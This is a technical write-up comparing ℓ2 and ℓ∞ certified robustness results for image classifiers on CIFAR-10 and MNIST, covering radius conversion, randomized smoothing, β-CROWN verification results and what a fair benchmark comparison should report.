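Published ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results use different radii and often different networks, so their verified accuracies aren't directly comparable. Converting the radii helps a little, but it is more informative to test one network under both norms and compare how many inputs each verifier leaves undecided.

### Converting benchmark radii

The factor √n between the two balls is about 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and 28 for MNIST. The table applies it to the radii that researchers use most:

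| Published radius | Largest ball of the other norm inside it | Smallest ball of the other norm around it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ2 0.008 | ℓ2 0.435 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.031 | ℓ2 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 24/255 (0.094) | ℓ∞ 0.43/255 | ℓ∞ 24/255 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 32/255 (0.125) | ℓ∞ 0.58/255 | ℓ∞ 32/255 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | ℓ2 0.1 | ℓ2 2.8 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ2 0.3 | ℓ2 8.4 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.011 | ℓ∞ 0.3 |
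| MNIST, ℓ2 1.0 | ℓ∞ 0.036 | ℓ∞ 1.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 are more than 18 times as far from the image as the surface of the ℓ2 ball of radius 24/255. Restricting pixels to their valid range still leaves at least one of these corners, because every pixel can move by the full ε in at least one direction as long as ε is at most 0.5.

No single conversion factor makes an ℓ2 radius and an ℓ∞ radius equally demanding. For a linear function with weights w, an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε can reduce the margin as much as an ℓ2 perturbation of radius ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If the function depends equally on k pixels, that ℓ2 radius is √k·ε, so the conversion depends on how many pixels affect the network's output. Matching the volumes of the two balls gives a different conversion, which pairs ℓ2 32/255 with about ℓ∞ 1.2/255 on CIFAR-10, but volume is a poor measure of how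 hard either problem is.

### ℓ∞ guarantees from ℓ2 certificates

An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.435 covers the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used this conversion in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* to set a record for ℓ∞ at the time. During training, they searched for a change to each image that fooled the smoothed classifier's average output over several noisy copies, then trained the base network on noisy versions of the changed image. This raised certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 to 58%, from the 43% that Cohen and colleagues had achieved.

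The best smoothed model from Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, converted from its ℓ2 guarantee, with 86.2% clean accuracy. Among methods designed for ℓ∞, a single network by Wong and Kolter had certified 53.9%, an ensemble 63.6%, and interval bound propagation 50.0%. The smoothing result holds only with high probability, and extra training data probably contributed to it. Interpolating between the results that Salman and colleagues report at different ℓ2 radii gives about 62% for their models trained without extra data and 68% for those trained with it.

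Later work has improved clean accuracy more than certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5, which converts to ℓ∞ radius 2.3/255. The older models of Salman and colleagues had already reached 63% certified accuracy at this radius with extra data. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) puts a diffusion model that removes the noise in front of an existing classifier. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) reports 59.8% certified accuracy for that approach and 61.9% for its own refinement, which classifies 90.3% of unperturbed images correctly.

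The LipNeXt network trained on generated images now comes close without sampling, since each certificate needs only one run of the network. Its certified accuracy is 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255.

Converting an ℓ2 guarantee into an ℓ∞ one lowers certified accuracy sharply at larger radii, because the ℓ2 ball has to reach every corner of the ℓ∞ box. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) collects the smoothing results for ℓ∞ 8/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The two best certified accuracies are 24% and 25.2%, compared with 40.06% for networks built from ℓ∞ distances. At 16/255, smoothing gets 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still called Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for ℓ∞ 8/255.

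### ℓ2 guarantees from ℓ∞ certificates

Converting a certificate from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 leaves the radius unchanged, so an ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255 gives an ℓ2 certificate of 2/255. That is a sixteenth of the ℓ2 radius of 32/255 at which Chiu and colleagues tested CNN-A-Adv. To reach that radius this way, a verifier would have to prove robustness at ℓ∞ 32/255, four times the largest ℓ∞ radius commonly used on CIFAR-10. Converting a certificate from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ and back reduces its radius by a factor of 55.

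MNIST is different because its usual ℓ∞ radii are large. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) verified 70.5% of images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 on an adversarially trained MNIST network. The same proofs cover every ℓ2 change up to length 0.3, so the network's verified accuracy at that ℓ2 radius was also at least 70.5%. This result came years before SDP-CROWN, and the network was trained without a penalty on its Lipschitz constant. On CNN-small ADV, another adversarially trained MNIST network, β-CROWN verified only 2.5% of images at a smaller ℓ2 radius of 0.25. Verified accuracy can therefore vary far more between two similarly described networks than between two verifiers.

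### One network, two norms

Two CIFAR-10 networks, CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Adv4, appear in both the ℓ∞ experiments of Wang and colleagues and the later ℓ2 experiments of Chiu and colleagues. This makes them the best available test of the gap. The table gives percentages of test images, and the last column divides verified accuracy by the PGD upper bound:

| Network, norm and radius | Verifier | PGD upper bound | Verified | Undecided | Share of bound |
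|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv, ℓ∞ 2/255 | β-CROWN | 50.0 | 44.0 | 6.0 | 88% |
| CNN-A-Adv, ℓ2 32/255 | β-CROWN | 63.5 | 12.5 | 51.0 | 20% |
| CNN-A-Adv, ℓ2 32/255 | Affine-image with branch and bound | 63.5 | 49.0 | 14.5 | 77% |
| CNN-A-Adv4, ℓ∞ 2/255 | β-CROWN | 49.5 | 46.0 | 3.5 | 93% |
| CNN-A-Adv4, ℓ2 32/255 | β-CROWN | 53.0 | 12.5 | 40.5 | 24% |
| CNN-A-Adv4, ℓ2 32/255 | Affine-image with branch and bound | 53.0 | 42.0 | 11.0 | 79% |

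With β-CROWN, the undecided share is roughly 8 to 12 times as large under ℓ2 as under ℓ∞. The affine-image method reduces the ratio to about two or three. Most of the gap on these networks has therefore closed, although the newest ℓ2 verifier still leaves more undecided than a 2021 verifier did under ℓ∞.

Chiu and colleagues report that CNN-A-Adv classifies 70.5% of clean images correctly. The ℓ∞ attack lowered this by about 20 percentage points and the ℓ2 attack by only 7, so the ℓ2 radius wasn't unusually hard for the network itself.

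The ℓ2 experiment was harder for bound propagation, though. Each first-layer neuron in these networks has 48 inputs, from a 4×4 patch in three colours, so the ℓ1 norm of its weights is at most √48, or about 6.9, times their ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius 2/255 can therefore move its preactivation by at most 13.9/255 times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, while an ℓ2 perturbation of radius 32/255 can move it by 32/255 times that norm. This makes every first-layer interval at least 2.3 times as wide in the ℓ2 experiment. An ℓ∞ radius would have to be at least 4.6/255 to produce intervals as wide. The intervals also don't account for the ℓ2 budget that the patches share.

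Semidefinite methods also rank differently under the two norms. On CNN-A-Adv under ℓ∞, a full semidefinite relaxation verified 39.6% of images and took more than 25 hours per image, while β-CROWN verified more in about 6 seconds per image. Under ℓ2, the methods that borrow from that relaxation verify the most images.

Several things besides the norm differ between the two studies. β-CROWN averaged below 6 seconds in Wang and colleagues' ℓ∞ runs but about 120 seconds in the ℓ2 runs, close to the 150-second limit for those runs. A longer limit could therefore raise the ℓ2 results, though the number of splits may grow too fast for it to help much. Wang and colleagues used the first 200 CIFAR-10 test images and a PGD attack with 200 steps. The ℓ2 percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which is consistent with using 200 images, but a stronger or weaker attack would still change the upper bound.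 Hardware and software also improved between the two studies. These differences probably don't explain a fall from 88% to 20% of the bound, but they make the smaller difference between 88% and 77% hard to interpret.

### Does robustness carry over?

Training for one norm can also give some robustness in the other, and the more robustness carries over, the less the choice of benchmark matters. When Qian and Wegman added adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks to their ℓ2 networks for CIFAR-10, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of length 1.5 rose from 10.1% to 20.4%. They also cite an experiment in which networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were more robust under ℓ2 than networks trained against ℓ2 attacks.

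But the amount that carries over is easy to overestimate. Qian and Wegman attacked an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, allowing ℓ2 changes up to length 3, enough to turn nine black pixels white. Its accuracy kept falling as the attack ran for longer:

| Attack iterations | ℓ∞-trained network | ℓ2 network with Lipschitz control |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.7% | 77.6% |
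| 1,000 | 51.5% | 20.3% |
| 10,000 | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6% | 20.1% |

The ℓ∞-trained network looks much better than the other network after 100 iterations but is clearly worse after a million. An ℓ2 radius of 3 is a severe test, since even a perfect ℓ∞ guarantee at radius 0.3 would only cover ℓ2 changes up to 0.3.

Proofs carry over less well than robustness to attacks. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, required each image to be safe in an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ ball at the same time. (An ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.) On CIFAR-10 the radii were 2, 0.1 and 2/255. The table turns their error rates into accuracies:

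| CIFAR-10 training method | Clean | Withstood attacks in all three norms | Proved in all three norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 72.9% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, all three norms | 64.6% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Provable, ℓ∞ (Wong and Kolter) | 61.1% | 48.1% | 0% |
| Provable, ℓ2 (Wong and Kolter) | 59.8% | 46.0% | 0% |
| MMR-Universal | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% |

The zeros don't show that ℓ2 robustness in particular was hard to prove, because failing to prove ℓ1 robustness is enough to produce a zero. They also depend on the verifiers available at the time, and newer ones might prove more. MMR-Universal, Croce and Hein's own method, produced the network that was least robust to attacks of the five, but they could prove almost all of its robustness.

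### An ℓ2 guarantee from ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together

MMR-Universal never trains for ℓ2 directly. It relies on a theorem about what ℓ1 and ℓ∞ guarantees imply for the norms between them.

Suppose that a classifier's answer can't change within ℓ1 radius a or within ℓ∞ radius b, and that neither ball contains the other. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the union of the two has radius

√(b² + (a − b)²/(n − 1))

For CIFAR-10 with a = 2 and b = 2/255, this is 0.037. The ℓ1 guarantee alone gives 0.036, so combining the two in this way adds almost nothing.

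A linear classifier allows a much better bound. The inputs on one side of a flat decision boundary form a convex set. If that set contains both balls, it also contains their convex hull, including all the points between them. Croce and Hein prove that the largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull has radius

a/√(a/b − t + t²), where t is the fractional part of a/b

This is roughly √(ab) and doesn't depend on n. For the CIFAR-10 radii it is 0.125, which is more than three times the radius from the union and almost exactly 32/255.

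The theorem gives the exact ℓ2 radius for the two-pixel classifier, which has margin 0.6 and weights (3, −4). Its ℓ1 radius is 0.6/4 = 0.15 and its ℓ∞ radius is 0.6/7 ≈ 0.086. Their ratio is 1.75, so t = 0.75 and the formula gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.15/1.25 = 0.12. This is exact because a corner of each ball touches the decision boundary, so the edge of the hull between those corners lies along the boundary. The union of the two balls, without the hull, guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.107.

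For a ReLU network, the hull argument works inside the linear region around the reference input, where all the boundaries are flat. Here a is the ℓ1 distance to the nearest region wall or decision boundary, and b is the same distance in ℓ∞. The training penalty in MMR-Universal pushes these walls and boundaries outwards in both norms. Separate ℓ1 and ℓ∞ proofs from a general verifier give only the radius from the union of the two balls, because the network may be nonlinear in the part of the hull outside them.

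### What a fair comparison has to report

Verified accuracy should be reported with accuracy under attack, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a low figure comes from a weak verifier or a fragile network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, for ℓ∞. The attack also has to be strong. With only 100 iterations, the attack in the MNIST experiment above would have given an upper bound of 91.7% on robust accuracy when the true figure was at most 7.6%, and nearly all of the apparent gap between verified accuracy and that bound would have come from the weakness of the attack.

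Testing several radii per norm is better than testing one, because any reasonable verifier closes the gap between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack at a small enough radius, and most fail to at a large one. The norms can then be compared at radii where the attacks succeed equally often. On CNN-A-Adv, 63.5% of images withstood the ℓ2 attack at radius 32/255 and 50% withstood the ℓ∞ attack at 2/255, so a somewhat larger ℓ2 radius would make a closer match.

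The training method matters as much as the radius, as the two MNIST networks show, so the report should give the norm and radius used in training and any penalty on Lipschitz constants. For branch and bound, it should also list the time limit and the share of images that reached that limit alongside the result.

Finally, the attack and the verifier must use the same pixel range. If the attack searches only valid images while the verifier covers the whole ball, the verifier has a harder problem and the gap between their results looks too large. If the attack searches the whole ball while the verifier covers only valid images, a sound verifier could prove an image robust that the attack appeared to break. Fromherz and colleagues' verifier returns "unknown" when the adversarial point it finds isn't a valid image.

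The size of a radius also depends on the scale of the pixels. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) normalises all its datasets, as is common. Normalisation usually divides each colour channel by its standard deviation, so if that is 0.25 in every channel, an ℓ2 radius of 0.094 becomes 0.376. If the standard deviations differ between channels, normalisation turns an ℓ2 ball into an ellipsoid, while an ℓ∞ box remains a box.
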